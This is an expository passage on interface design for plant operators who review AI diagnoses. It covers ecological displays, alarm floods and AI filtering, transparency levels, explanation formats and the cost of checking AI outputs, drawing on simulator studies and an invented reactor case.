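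Other sensors can fail too. If the flow meter wrongly read 6 kg a second while the cooling was normal, the display would show a large surplus of heat, but the thermometer would stay steady. The operator would know that some instrument was wrong and could check the individual readings. The estimate of heat produced is less reliable, because if the ingredient builds up unreacted and then reacts all at once, the reactor can produce much more heat than the display shows. An ecological display therefore needs good sensors and a sound model of the process, and operators have to know what each bar is calculated from.

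Placing the readings together probably saves time in itself. The principle of *proximity compatibility* is that information people have to combine in their heads should be displayed close together. *Ecological interface design, the proximity compatibility principle* compared two ecological interfaces in a road-traffic task, only one of which also followed this principle. People finished faster with that one because they gathered information faster.

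### Where better displays helped operators

The main trials of these displays measured how well operators ran a simulated plant. Operators did not judge an AI's advice in any of them, so any benefit for reviewing AI outputs is an inference.

Designers most often quote figures from NOVA Chemicals. According to Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006), 21 operators at an ethylene site volunteered in 2004 to handle simulated upsets, which plant experts had chosen from past incidents. Ten used traditional displays with one window per screen. The other eleven used displays based on research by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group led by the control-system maker Honeywell. These displays showed several levels of detail at once, had built-in trends and used colour sparingly.

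| | Traditional displays | Newer displays |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the problem before any alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Dealt with it successfully | 70% | 96% |
| Average time to finish | 18.1 min | 10.6 min |

These are big differences, and a display consultant was still quoting the NOVA figures in a trade magazine nearly two decades later (Lee, 2025). But the two groups came from different units of the site, and each worked on a simulator of its own unit with the displays it used every day, so differences between the units or their crews could explain part of the gap. The newer displays also changed many things together, so the trial cannot show how much the colours, trends or levels contributed.

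Noticing a problem before the first alarm is especially valuable for review because it adds minutes to the start of the time available. The same benefit appeared in a better-controlled experiment at the Halden project. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested six licensed crews on a full-scope simulator of the type of reactor they worked on (a replica control room driven by a model of the whole plant).

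Each crew handled six scenarios and used three kinds of display: computerised versions of the old wall panels, an improved version with some trends and graphics, and ecological displays. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the turbine operators. Procedures could resolve the problem in only half of the scenarios. An expert scored each operator against a solution prepared beforehand, once for the five to ten minutes before the first alarm and again for the half hour or so afterwards.

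The ecological displays had a marked advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios that the procedures did not cover. Once the alarms had started, the displays made little difference, although the theory had predicted that they would also help operators solve unfamiliar problems. The experiment had six turbine operators, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, it is better evidence that these displays help operators notice unexpected events than that they help operators deal with them.

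Diagnosing faults is closer to what a reviewer does. In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, Jamieson (2007) used a petrochemical simulator to compare professional operators' current displays with two ecological versions. Operators finished faster and took fewer control actions with either ecological version, but they diagnosed faults better and earned higher performance scores only with the one that also included information about their tasks. Showing the physics may therefore not be enough unless the screen also reflects what operators have to do.

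The trial of the redesigned coal-plant screens had less clear results. Eight operators ran four scenarios with both the old and the new screens, and half of them started with the new ones. They were no faster overall with the new screens. In the scenario where an air damper stuck, all four operators who started with the new screens noticed it on their first run, but none of the four who started with the old ones did. Over both runs, six of the eight operators noticed it with the new screens and three with the old. The first runs are the fairer comparison because the operators knew what was coming by the second.

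However, operators noticed a different stuck damper sooner on the old screens. In the hardest scenario, one operator on each set of screens lost the unit's entire output. The operators had used the old screens for years and had only a 90-minute introduction to the new ones, so the trial may understate the benefit of the new ones. But the consultants were testing their own method, which may have biased the results in its favor.

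Idaho National Laboratory tested the overview screen separately in August 2017. One crew of three licensed operators took 42 minutes 49 seconds to start up a simulated nuclear plant's turbine with the existing analogue controls, 38 minutes 24 seconds with new digital controls, and 34 minutes 44 seconds with the digital controls plus an overview. The researchers could not vary the order of the runs, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The crew's ratings of workload and situation awareness (knowing the state of the process, what it means and where it is heading) did not differ significantly between the set-ups, and the operators preferred the analogue controls they knew.

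The eye-tracking results may matter more for review. With the overview, the turbine operator spent less time looking at the digital control screens and more at steam readings elsewhere on the boards. The researchers suggest that the overview drew attention to particular values, which the operator then confirmed on other instruments. If so, the same habit of checking might help operators review AI outputs, though this is an optimistic interpretation of one person's eye movements.

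### When alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them

Even a well-designed screen is hard to use during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. One fault can set off many alarms. When the invented plant's valve sticks, the system may report low water flow, warm return water, high temperature and rising pressure, followed by more alarms from equipment downstream. Each alarm is correct, but the operator has to work out that they share a cause.

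Two industry documents, the British guide EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2, set the threshold for an alarm flood at about ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. EPRI puts the acceptable and manageable maximum at 150 to 300 alarms a day, or one every five to ten minutes. The Nebraska station averaged almost 500 a day, with peaks above 1,000. Daily averages can also hide floods. A plant with 150 alarms a day meets the benchmark even if 100 of them arrive in the same ten minutes.

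The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is the standard example of what an alarm flood can do. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and trapped liquid built up in a vessel. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists among the causes too many alarms, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms alone would not have revealed the closed valve, because the screen showed it as open. A display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out might have revealed it, if it used flow meter readings rather than the valve's reported position.

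### What AI filtering hides

AI can reduce a flood of alarms in three ways. It can group alarms that have tended to occur together, so that twenty alarms appear under one heading such as "loss of cooling". It can rank them, using the current state of the plant to estimate which ones need action soonest. Or it can suppress those it classifies as duplicates or consequences of another fault.

Control rooms already use fixed rules to prioritize and filter some alarms. Engineers assign priorities in advance and may write a rule that suppresses a low-flow alarm whenever its pump is switched off on purpose. Operators can learn these rules, and engineers can test them. A learned filter may treat the same alarm differently from day to day because other readings have changed. It can handle combinations of readings that no rule covers, but operators cannot easily predict what it will hide.

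The case for filtering is still strong. The grid assistant eGridGPT is meant to sort 1,000 alarms an hour, or about 167 every ten minutes, which is more than anyone can read properly. Without a filter, operators under pressure will pick out the familiar alarms or the latest ones. An AI could choose better than that, but it could still leave out something important.

Suppose a flood contains 200 alarms, of which ten matter. The filter hides 95% of the unimportant ones and mistakenly hides 5% of the important ones. The operator sees about 19 alarms, and half of them matter. But if the mistakes are independent, there is a 40% chance that the filter has hidden at least one of the ten important alarms.

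Suppression also means that the operator can no longer be sure what a missing alarm means. If every alarm is visible, the absence of a high-pressure alarm is evidence that the pressure is within its limits. With suppression, it could also mean that the AI classed the alarm as unimportant and hid it. Filtering can also hide the order in which the alarms occurred. The first alarm in a flood often points to the original fault, but a list sorted by importance may put it near the bottom or leave it out.

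The risk is greatest when the same AI filters the alarms and diagnoses the fault. In the urgent case, an AI that has diagnosed a faulty thermometer might suppress the high-temperature alarm as false and rank the warm return water as minor. The remaining alarms would fit the diagnosis because the AI had removed the ones that did not, so an operator could not use them as an independent check.

Grouping alarms is safer than suppressing them in this respect, provided the operator can open the group. An interface that suppresses alarms can at least show how many it has hidden and let the operator restore the full list, in time order, with a single action. Alarms from the separate safety system should stay visible whatever the AI concludes, because they are among the best evidence against a wrong diagnosis. Alarm ranking has been tested with people, including in a simulated formaldehyde plant experiment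 that also varied alarm priorities, but ranking alarms while keeping them all visible is a much milder change than filtering some out.

### Screens that change with the situation

AI could also change what the screens show. A simple version would recognise the situation and open a screen that engineers had prepared for it. Operators in the Idaho study asked for a similar feature, an overview that would detect the plant's mode and adjust its contents to match. The coal-plant redesign included two screens for cutting the station's output quickly, which used to require many separate displays, and operators found the new screens very helpful.

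A more ambitious proposal is to have a language model compose a new screen on the spot. This is most appealing in an event that nobody prepared for, when the relevant readings may be scattered over a dozen displays. In the urgent case, a good generated screen would show the safety system's temperatures, the return water and the reactor pressure side by side, so the operator could check all three in seconds.

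But the AI would be choosing the evidence. If it diagnosed a faulty thermometer, it might build a screen showing the thermometer's maintenance history and past errors. Every item could be accurate, and the operator would still not see the warm water leaving the jacket. A fixed reactor screen includes the cooling whether or not the AI would select it.

Experienced operators also rely on knowing where things are. One operator in the coal-plant trial liked the new screens but said it would take a while to learn where everything was. If the layout changed in each emergency, operators would have to do some of that learning when they had the least time for it. The Idaho crew liked being able to read the overview from across the room, which helped the supervisor follow what the others were doing. A changing layout could make this teamwork harder, because the supervisor would first have to work out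 what the screen was showing.

Generated screens are also hard to test. The redesigned coal-plant screens included radar plots, which join one reading from each of eight coal mills into a single shape. These worked badly once several mills had shut down, and one operator compared the result to a "squashed bug". The designers replaced the plots after the trial. A screen that an AI composes during an emergency can't be tried out this way before operators have to rely on it.

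For now, it is safer to keep the overview and main control screens in fixed places and let the AI suggest which tested screen to open next. If the AI also generates its own view, that view can appear in a separate area where it covers nothing else, with each value linked to its place on the standard screens. The operator can then use the AI's selection as a shortcut and still look for evidence the AI left out.

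## Showing the AI's reasoning

In the urgent case, the operator can check the AI's wrong diagnosis against the process displays. An interface could also show how the AI reached that diagnosis, which might expose the mistake sooner. But an explanation takes time to read, and a convincing one could make the operator more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

Transparency usually means how far the interface shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Engineers in some fields use the word for almost the opposite, automation that works so smoothly that the user never notices it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call the two ideas "seeing-into" and "seeing-through". They use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of choosing the wrong one. The aircraft had software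 that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing assumed that the software would work reliably in the background and left it out of the pilots' manual. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots fought a system they could not see or understand.

An operator has to accept or reject an AI diagnosis, so the designer has to decide how much of the reasoning to show. Hiding automation is sometimes right when the user has no such decision to make. For example, electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently, and few drivers would want an explanation of each correction.

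### What, why and what next

The best-known framework for that decision is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 shows what the system is doing or proposing, level 2 adds the reasoning behind it, and level 3 adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. One test interface, for a robot accompanying soldiers, showed the robot's resources at level 1, its priorities at level 2 and the effect on its future resources at level 3.

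For the invented plant's wrong diagnosis, the levels might look like this:

| Level | On the operator's screen |
|---|---|
| 1. What | Main thermometer faulty. Reactor normal. No action needed. |
| 2. Why | Feed rate steady. Cooling valve commanded fully open. This thermometer read high twice last year. |
| 3. What next | Main thermometer will keep climbing. Safety system's thermometers will read about 170 °C and stay level. No automatic shutdown. |

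With level 1 alone, the operator has to start the review from scratch. Level 2 shows that the AI based its diagnosis on the command sent to the cooling valve, not on the valve's actual position, which is a mistake. An operator who knows the difference will check the water flow next, but one who reads quickly will see three sensible reasons and may become more confident in the wrong answer.

Level 3 is the most useful here because it includes a prediction that the operator can test. The AI in this example has no connection to the safety system, which engineers keep separate, so it doesn't receive the readings from that system's thermometers, which are already at about 180 °C and rising. The operator can refute the diagnosis by glancing at them, without understanding the AI. The other prediction, that the main thermometer's reading will keep rising, doesn't help test the diagnosis because it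 would come true whether the thermometer or the valve was at fault.

All three levels together come to about 40 words, which take about ten seconds to read at an ordinary speed of four words a second. An operator with two minutes for review can spare that, but in the version of the case with 20 seconds, reading all three levels would take half the available time.

Skraaning and colleagues criticize the model for weak conceptual foundations, ambiguity about what belongs at each level, and overstated claims. Designers have put the same kind of information at different levels, or at several levels at once, and even the laboratory that created the model has not assigned levels consistently across its own interfaces. In the plant example, "no automatic shutdown" is a prediction, but it is also the reason for "no action needed", so it could belong at more than one level. If level 2 on one interface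 contains what another interface shows at level 3, the results of experiments that compare levels cannot be combined.

The experimental results were also mixed. Task performance sometimes rose with the level of transparency and sometimes didn't. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on situation awareness were rare and small. Skraaning and colleagues add that a comparison condition without the model's information would have tested the model better, and that almost all the research comes from military command and control. They consider it premature to treat the model as validated. It still works as a checklist of things an operator might want to know, but the evidence doesn't support using it as a scale on which higher levels are better.

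### What nuclear crews did with more information

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the three experiments most relevant to a control room, all run with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The first two concerned the small automatic devices that run throughout a plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists these as interlocks, which block unsafe actions; controllers, which regulate values such as temperature; limitations and protections, which keep values within operating and safety limits; and programs, which switch groups of components on or off in sequence.

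With the ordinary displays, operators had to infer much of the automation's activity from its effects on the process. The transparent displays showed this activity next to the relevant component. They also had dedicated views for following controllers and programs in detail, and verbal messages about what the automation was doing. In the first experiment the messages covered what had failed, and in the second they could also cover why.

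The third experiment, in 2009, used a different kind of automation. A software agent carried out the start-up procedure itself, taking the plant from cold to 50% power, while the operators watched and dealt with failures. In the less transparent condition, the operators had to work out what the agent was doing from the process readings. In the more transparent condition, separate displays showed its past, current and planned activities.

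The fullest account of the results is in van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 transparency experiments:

| Effect of more transparency | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting deviations in the process | Better | Worse |
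| Verifying system information | Better | Worse |
| Completing the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload, as operators rated it | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in experiment 2 only | No difference |

The benefit in the first two experiments may be less solid than it looks in the table. Participants rated their own situation awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that these ratings reflect confidence more than actual awareness. An earlier Halden paper, *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Skjerve and colleagues, 2002), appears to describe the same two experiments. It reports a clear improvement in how well operators and automation performed together only in the second experiment, after the first had shown what to change in the design. If these are the same experiments, the stronger result came from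 the interface that added the "why".

Skraaning and Jamieson explain the third result by suggesting that the principle may not extend from simple devices to agents. This is plausible, because a mark beside a valve can show everything its controller does, while an agent running a whole start-up has plans and priorities that take extra work to follow. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators may not have had the capacity to monitor both the process and the agent, and the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. Separate displays can't be the whole explanation, though, because the first two experiments also had some dedicated displays.

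The contents of the agent displays may have mattered too. *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011) contains slides that Jamieson presented at a Norwegian industry forum, which appear to show the same displays. The displays gave a good overview and helped operators predict what came next. When the agent met a problem, it paused, held the plant steady and waited for the operator to fix the problem and press "Continue". At that point, operators found the agent's strategy unclear. In the three-level model, the displays provided plenty of "what" and "what next" information but too little "why" information when operators had to step in.

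Other features of the 2009 experiment make the comparison harder to interpret. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, and the researchers also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for moments when the crews might have lost track of the plant while the agent ran it. They found 17 probable cases and had experts examine them, but concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent. The type of automation, the layout and the content all changed together between the experiments, so it is impossible to tell which change removed the benefit.

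In six of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants had to judge a system's proposals. That task is closer to reviewing an AI's fault diagnoses than to overseeing a valve controller or an agent running the plant. In three of the six, people given more transparent advice accepted more of the right proposals or rejected more of the wrong ones, and workload did not rise in any. Response times rose in one, fell in two and stayed the same in another. This is the best evidence for showing an AI's reasons, but most participants in the wider set of 17 studies were students or other non-experts.

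### Reasons that have to be read in seconds

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* reports an experiment in which Tatasciore and Loft gave participants 12 or 25 seconds to decide, with automated advice, which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. When the interface showed more of the reasons for the advice, participants made more accurate decisions, trusted the advice more and found the system more usable. The extra reasoning did not make up for the shorter time limit, which also raised participants' workload.

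Showing the AI's reasoning is worthwhile under time pressure, but it can't justify giving operators less time. As a hypothetical example, suppose operators who have 25 seconds and see little reasoning get 80% of decisions right, showing more reasoning adds five percentage points, and cutting the time to 12 seconds subtracts ten. Operators who have 12 seconds and see more reasoning would then get 75% right. That is better than the 70% they would get in 12 seconds with little reasoning, but worse than the 80% they would get in 25 seconds with little reasoning.

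Showing more information can speed up decisions. In another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that greater transparency made correct decisions faster as well as more common. An AI's explanation can save people from looking up or working out the same facts themselves, though that probably depends on the task. Anyone choosing a vehicle would need to know its speed and fuel use anyway, but an operator who reads how much weight an AI gave to a thermometer's history may learn only about the AI and nothing about the reactor.

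One compromise is to let people choose how much reasoning they see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this with the vehicle task, in which having the choice made participants' decisions no more accurate than a fixed setting did. Participants worked with low transparency, with high transparency, and with a choice between the two. When they could choose, they picked high transparency on 41% of missions.

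High transparency on its own didn't improve accuracy in these two studies either, although it made decisions faster, so there was little to gain from choosing between the settings. When the researchers pooled all their work with the vehicle task, high transparency did improve accuracy. The studies therefore don't show that choice is harmful. It is more worrying for a control room that people asked for more reasoning when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would have more serious consequences. The invented plant's wrong diagnosis looks easy because it names a common fault and calls for no action, so an operator who opens explanations only for hard cases would probably not open this one.

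### Ways of explaining a diagnosis

Some models are simple enough for a person to follow directly. Others, including most neural networks, need a separate technique to explain their outputs afterwards, and these simplified explanations can leave out factors that affected the output. A language model's own explanation may be even less accurate, because the reasons it writes for a diagnosis don't necessarily match the calculation that produced the diagnosis.

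*Ranked contributing sensors* is the simplest format. The software changes one input at a time to its normal value, runs the model again and records how much the result changes. Suppose the invented plant's AI gives "faulty thermometer" a score of 0.90. Without the thermometer's history of faults, the score falls to 0.55, so the history contributed 0.35. With a normal valve command, it falls to 0.70, a contribution of 0.20. With a normal temperature for the water leaving the jacket, it rises to 0.97, so the warm water counted against the diagnosis, but only by 0.07. Inputs can depend on each other, so widely used methods such as SHAP average over many combinations of changes. The warm water is the best clue but ranks last, so a screen with room for only the top two contributors would leave it out.

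A *heat map* uses colour to show how much each input influenced the AI's output. For a plant, each row might be a sensor and each column a minute, with brighter cells where a reading had more influence. An operator can see at a glance that the AI relied on the last five minutes of readings from one thermometer, but not whether that was sensible.

A *counterfactual* gives a small change that would have altered the output, such as "If the return water were above 50 °C, the diagnosis would be lost cooling." This is quick to read and points to one reading that the operator can check. But the 50 °C threshold comes from the model, not from the physics of the reactor. In the invented plant, cooling water that enters the jacket at 20 °C normally leaves at 40 °C, but it leaves at just under 47 °C when the valve is stuck. An operator who compares 47 °C with the threshold will accept the diagnosis,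 but would have rejected it after comparing 47 °C with the normal 40 °C.

*Similar past cases* are earlier events in which the readings looked much like the present ones. Operators already learn from incident reports, so the format is familiar, and each past case includes its outcome. However, the search can return only events that the plant has already had. If the plant has had a dozen thermometer faults and no stuck cooling valves, the search will return thermometer faults even when a valve is stuck.

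The table gives rough reading times for the invented plant, based on four words a second and three seconds for each look at a reading or a patch of colour.

| Format | Reading the explanation | Comparing it with the plant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 13 words, 3 s | 1 reading, 3 s | 6 s |
| Ranked list of five sensors | 15 words, 4 s | 5 readings, 15 s | 19 s |
| Heat map with four bright patches | 4 looks, 12 s | 4 readings, 12 s | 24 s |
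| Three past cases | 90 words, 23 s | 3 readings for each, 27 s | 50 s |

Comparing the explanation with the plant takes at least half the time in every row, and a hurried operator can skip it. In the routine case, the operator has 36 seconds for each output, so reading the past cases would leave only 13 seconds for the readings.

### Persuading without informing

An explanation helps the operator judge whether an output is correct if the explanation would have looked different had the AI been wrong. If the AI can give equally good reasons for right and wrong outputs, its reasons are not evidence of whether an output is correct, although they may still make people more willing to accept it.

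In the routine case, 5% of outputs are wrong. Suppose the operator finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the right outputs. If it is also convincing for 90% of the wrong ones, an output with a convincing explanation is still wrong 5% of the time, so the explanation doesn't help the operator tell right outputs from wrong ones. If it is convincing for only 30% of the wrong ones, the chance of an error falls to 1.7% when the explanation is convincing and rises to 27% when it is not. In signal detection theory, informative explanations like these improve sensitivity, whereas uninformative ones can only change response bias, usually towards accepting.

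That shift has appeared in experiments. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that more transparency usually makes people's use of advice more accurate, but some studies have found no benefit, and in one case people became less accurate because they tended to agree with the advice. Similarly, operators liked the agent displays in Johnsen and trusted the automation more, but the evaluation found that detection of problems got worse. In another of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, airline pilots verified recommended diversions less often when the advice was more transparent. They may have treated the reasons as a substitute for checking.

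Designers can check whether each line of an explanation would still be true if the AI's diagnosis were wrong. "This thermometer read high twice last year" would be true whether or not the thermometer is faulty today. A prediction about the safety system's thermometers would fail if the diagnosis were wrong, and the operator can test it on instruments that the AI doesn't control.

### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

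Air traffic control is one of the few other jobs in which trained people must judge a computer's advice quickly while the situation keeps changing. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of explanations with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm generated many sets of altered routes to keep aircraft apart, scored them and improved the best.

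One display showed only the algorithm's chosen solution: the new routes, the instructions to give each aircraft, and how close the aircraft would come to each other. The other used a heat map of the routes the algorithm had explored. Green areas were safe for an aircraft to fly through, and red areas would bring it too close to another. This heat map showed the traffic itself, unlike the sensor heat map for the invented plant. A controller who wondered why an aircraft could not turn left could see that the turn led into a red area.

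Brain recordings indicated lower mental workload with the heat map, and participants rated themselves more willing to use the tool, though that difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.048). They did not think the heat map would improve their work more than the plain display would. In interviews, the students generally preferred the heat map, but the experts favoured the plain display. The experts worried that the colours would clutter the screen, hide critical information and narrow their attention. Participants thought the detailed explanations were more valuable for training and planning than for live traffic.

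The study did not measure whether the heat map helped anyone reject a bad solution, and the analysis used one scenario per display for each participant. A lower workload could mean that the picture made the traffic easier to understand, or that people thought less about whether the solution was right. The experts' objections may be more useful for a control room, because the experts averaged 15 years' experience and their objections match what happened with the separate agent displays in the nuclear simulator.

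Cartocci and colleagues also describe earlier work in which controllers valued explanations most when they disagreed with the AI or had to document a decision. When the advice matched what they expected, they often didn't need an explanation. This supports putting long explanations behind a button, but not hiding all of the reasoning. An operator who already suspects the thermometer will agree with a diagnosis that wrongly blames it, and will never press the button.

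### What to show at once

The operator should see a few things without asking. They are the conclusion and proposed action, the main unmeasured assumption behind the conclusion, the strongest reading against it, and a prediction that would soon fail if the conclusion were wrong. For the invented plant, the screen could show:

- Main thermometer faulty; no action needed.
- Depends on: cooling valve open (command, not measured).
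- Against: return water 47 °C, normally 40 °C.
- Check: safety system's thermometers should be level near 170 °C.

Reading this takes about seven seconds and checking the safety system's thermometers takes three more, so both fit even in the 20-second version of the case. The 47 °C and the normal value should come straight from the process data, so that the AI cannot play them down. The AI might still fail to pick out the best contrary reading, which is another reason to keep the ordinary reactor screen in view. The layout is based on general results from the experiments, none of which tested it directly. They found that reasons help people judge proposals, that people don't reliably ask for reasons when the stakes are high, and that operators can lose track of what the plant is doing while following displays about the automation.

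The nuclear experiments also support putting these lines on the process display, next to the thermometer and the cooling valve, rather than on a separate AI screen, although they did not test placement by itself. Full sensor rankings, heat maps, past cases and any long written account can go behind a single button. They are useful to an operator who disagrees with the AI and has a few minutes to find out why, a supervisor writing up the decision, or a trainee learning what the AI tends to get wrong.

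## Making an AI output quick to check

The most useful line in the suggested layout for the reactor was the prediction that the safety system's thermometers should stay level near 170 °C if the diagnosis is right. An operator can check that in three seconds by looking at the thermometers. Few AI outputs come with such a quick test, and accepting an output usually takes a single click, so an operator with a full queue always has a reason to accept without checking.

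### What a check costs

*Verification cost* is the time and effort it takes to find out whether an output is right. Accepting the output without a check costs almost nothing now, but it may cost a lot later if the output is wrong. A rough comparison is:

*value of checking = chance the output is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of acting on the error*

Checking is worthwhile when this value exceeds the verification cost.

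In the routine case, 5% of outputs are wrong. Suppose that acting on a wrong one gives the crew 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) of extra work. In the simple model of error detection, with *τ* at 60 seconds, a 36-second check finds an error 45% of the time. It saves 0.05 × 0.45 × 1,200 = 27 seconds on average, which is less than the 36 seconds it takes. If a better screen halves *τ* to 30 seconds, the same check finds 70% of errors and saves 42 seconds on average, which is more than it takes, even though the operator is no more diligent than before.

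Halving *τ* raises the number of errors caught over the shift from about 2.3 to about 3.5 of the five, with no extra review time. The operator would need two hours instead of one to catch that many on the old screen.

A better interface can also shorten the delay before checking starts, while the operator reads the output and opens the right display. With 36 seconds for each output, the errors caught out of five would be:

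| | Checking starts after 20 s | Checking starts after 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| *τ* = 60 s | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| *τ* = 30 s | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Showing the evidence sooner helps about as much as making it quicker to interpret. But the gain depends on operators still spending the full 36 seconds. If they finish faster instead, they may catch no more errors than before.

### Explanations that shorten the check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld think it matters much less, for a single decision, whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning. Their main example is a maze. If an AI only reports that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check, but if the AI draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a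 wall.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments to support their argument. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and each time the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people also achieved a gain with just the AI's answer and confidence score. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld could see the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable. All five successes involved mazes or questions with definite answers, which are easier to check than most diagnoses.

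*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance, in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI explained its answer by highlighting a route, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong. The highlighting made no measurable difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest (50 by 50 squares), where following the highlighted route took much less effort than solving the maze alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

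In one version, the route turned blue where it crossed the wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Software that can colour an illegal route could also reject the answer itself. A plant could still do something similar by having ordinary software compare an AI's prediction with a reading the AI never received and mark any mismatch.

A diagnosis is also harder to check than a maze route because several faults can fit the same symptoms. If the AI's route crosses a wall, that route is wrong, though Fok and Weld point out that a legal one may still exist. They also suggest that if the question were which of three exits is nearest, drawing all three routes would help much more than drawing one. Diagnosis resembles that question, so an operator can judge "faulty thermometer" more easily when the interface also shows "stuck cooling valve" and the readings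 that each fault would produce.

### Evidence compared with explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared raw evidence with AI explanations. The researchers asked 162 members of the public to check facts that a language model had extracted from three articles about wildlife research. They had the model write plausible errors for about 30% of these entries. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry by keyword, and a third read an AI explanation of it.

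Irons and colleagues report each group's accuracy and how often it accepted entries. Those averages give a rough estimate of how many errors each group caught, and of its sensitivity and response bias:

| Help available | Time per correct judgement | Errors caught | Right entries rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 s | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
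| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

By this estimate, the groups were about equally good at telling right entries from wrong ones, but the AI explanation made people much more willing to accept entries. This did not show up in overall accuracy, which was between 81% and 86% in every group, with no significant difference, because most entries were right. A company that measured only speed and accuracy would probably have chosen to show the explanation.

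The model that gave the answers also wrote the explanations. It was told to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one. Participants believed that a different AI had checked each entry. A plant that adds a second AI to explain or approve the first one's output could create the same false impression of an independent check.

The three paragraphs were a good compromise for simple facts. For entries that summarised or listed several points, people with the whole article did better than those with the AI explanation. They may also have done better than those with the three paragraphs, since a short extract can leave out what the reviewer needs, but that difference could be due to chance.

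### Paying to check

People may also check less when they see more of the AI's reasoning. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) had people choose uncrewed vehicles for missions with advice that was sometimes wrong. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but lost money when they did. They checked more often, and rejected more of the wrong advice, when a mistake would be expensive.

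Participants who saw more of the system's reasoning checked less, and their decisions were no more accurate than those of other participants. They also didn't spend extra time on high-risk decisions, as the others did.

Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, which is reasonable for their task, where checking cost money and accuracy did not suffer. Less checking is more worrying in a control room, where the AI's reasons can contain the same mistake as its advice and one missed error can be serious. Designers who display the AI's reasons should at least measure whether operators still look at the evidence.

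### Putting the evidence within reach

The interface should show raw trends beside the AI's diagnosis. For the reactor, one graph can show the readings from the main thermometer and the safety system's thermometers over the last ten minutes. An operator can see that the lines climb together without reading a number. If the main thermometer had failed, its line would climb away from the others. The graph should have a fixed scale, because an AI that chose the scale could make the rise look smaller. It should also plot readings rather than illustrate the AI's conclusion. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking language-model answers in food science, cites evidence that even experts trusted wrong answers too much when they came with helpful-looking graphics.

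Each statement also needs a link to its source, preferably one that opens on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess claims, each shown with an AI's verdict and two documents that opened in place. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in which people followed links to outside pages only 22–28% of the time. The tasks differed, so having the documents on the same screen may not explain the whole gap. Written explanations also led people to read less of the evidence in Warren and colleagues' study. About 56% of those given an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one.

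A link can still lead to weak evidence. The AI output "Cooling valve open" might link to the controller's command, which reads "open" even if the valve hasn't opened. The operator needs to see the measured water flow next to the command, with labels that distinguish commands from measurements.

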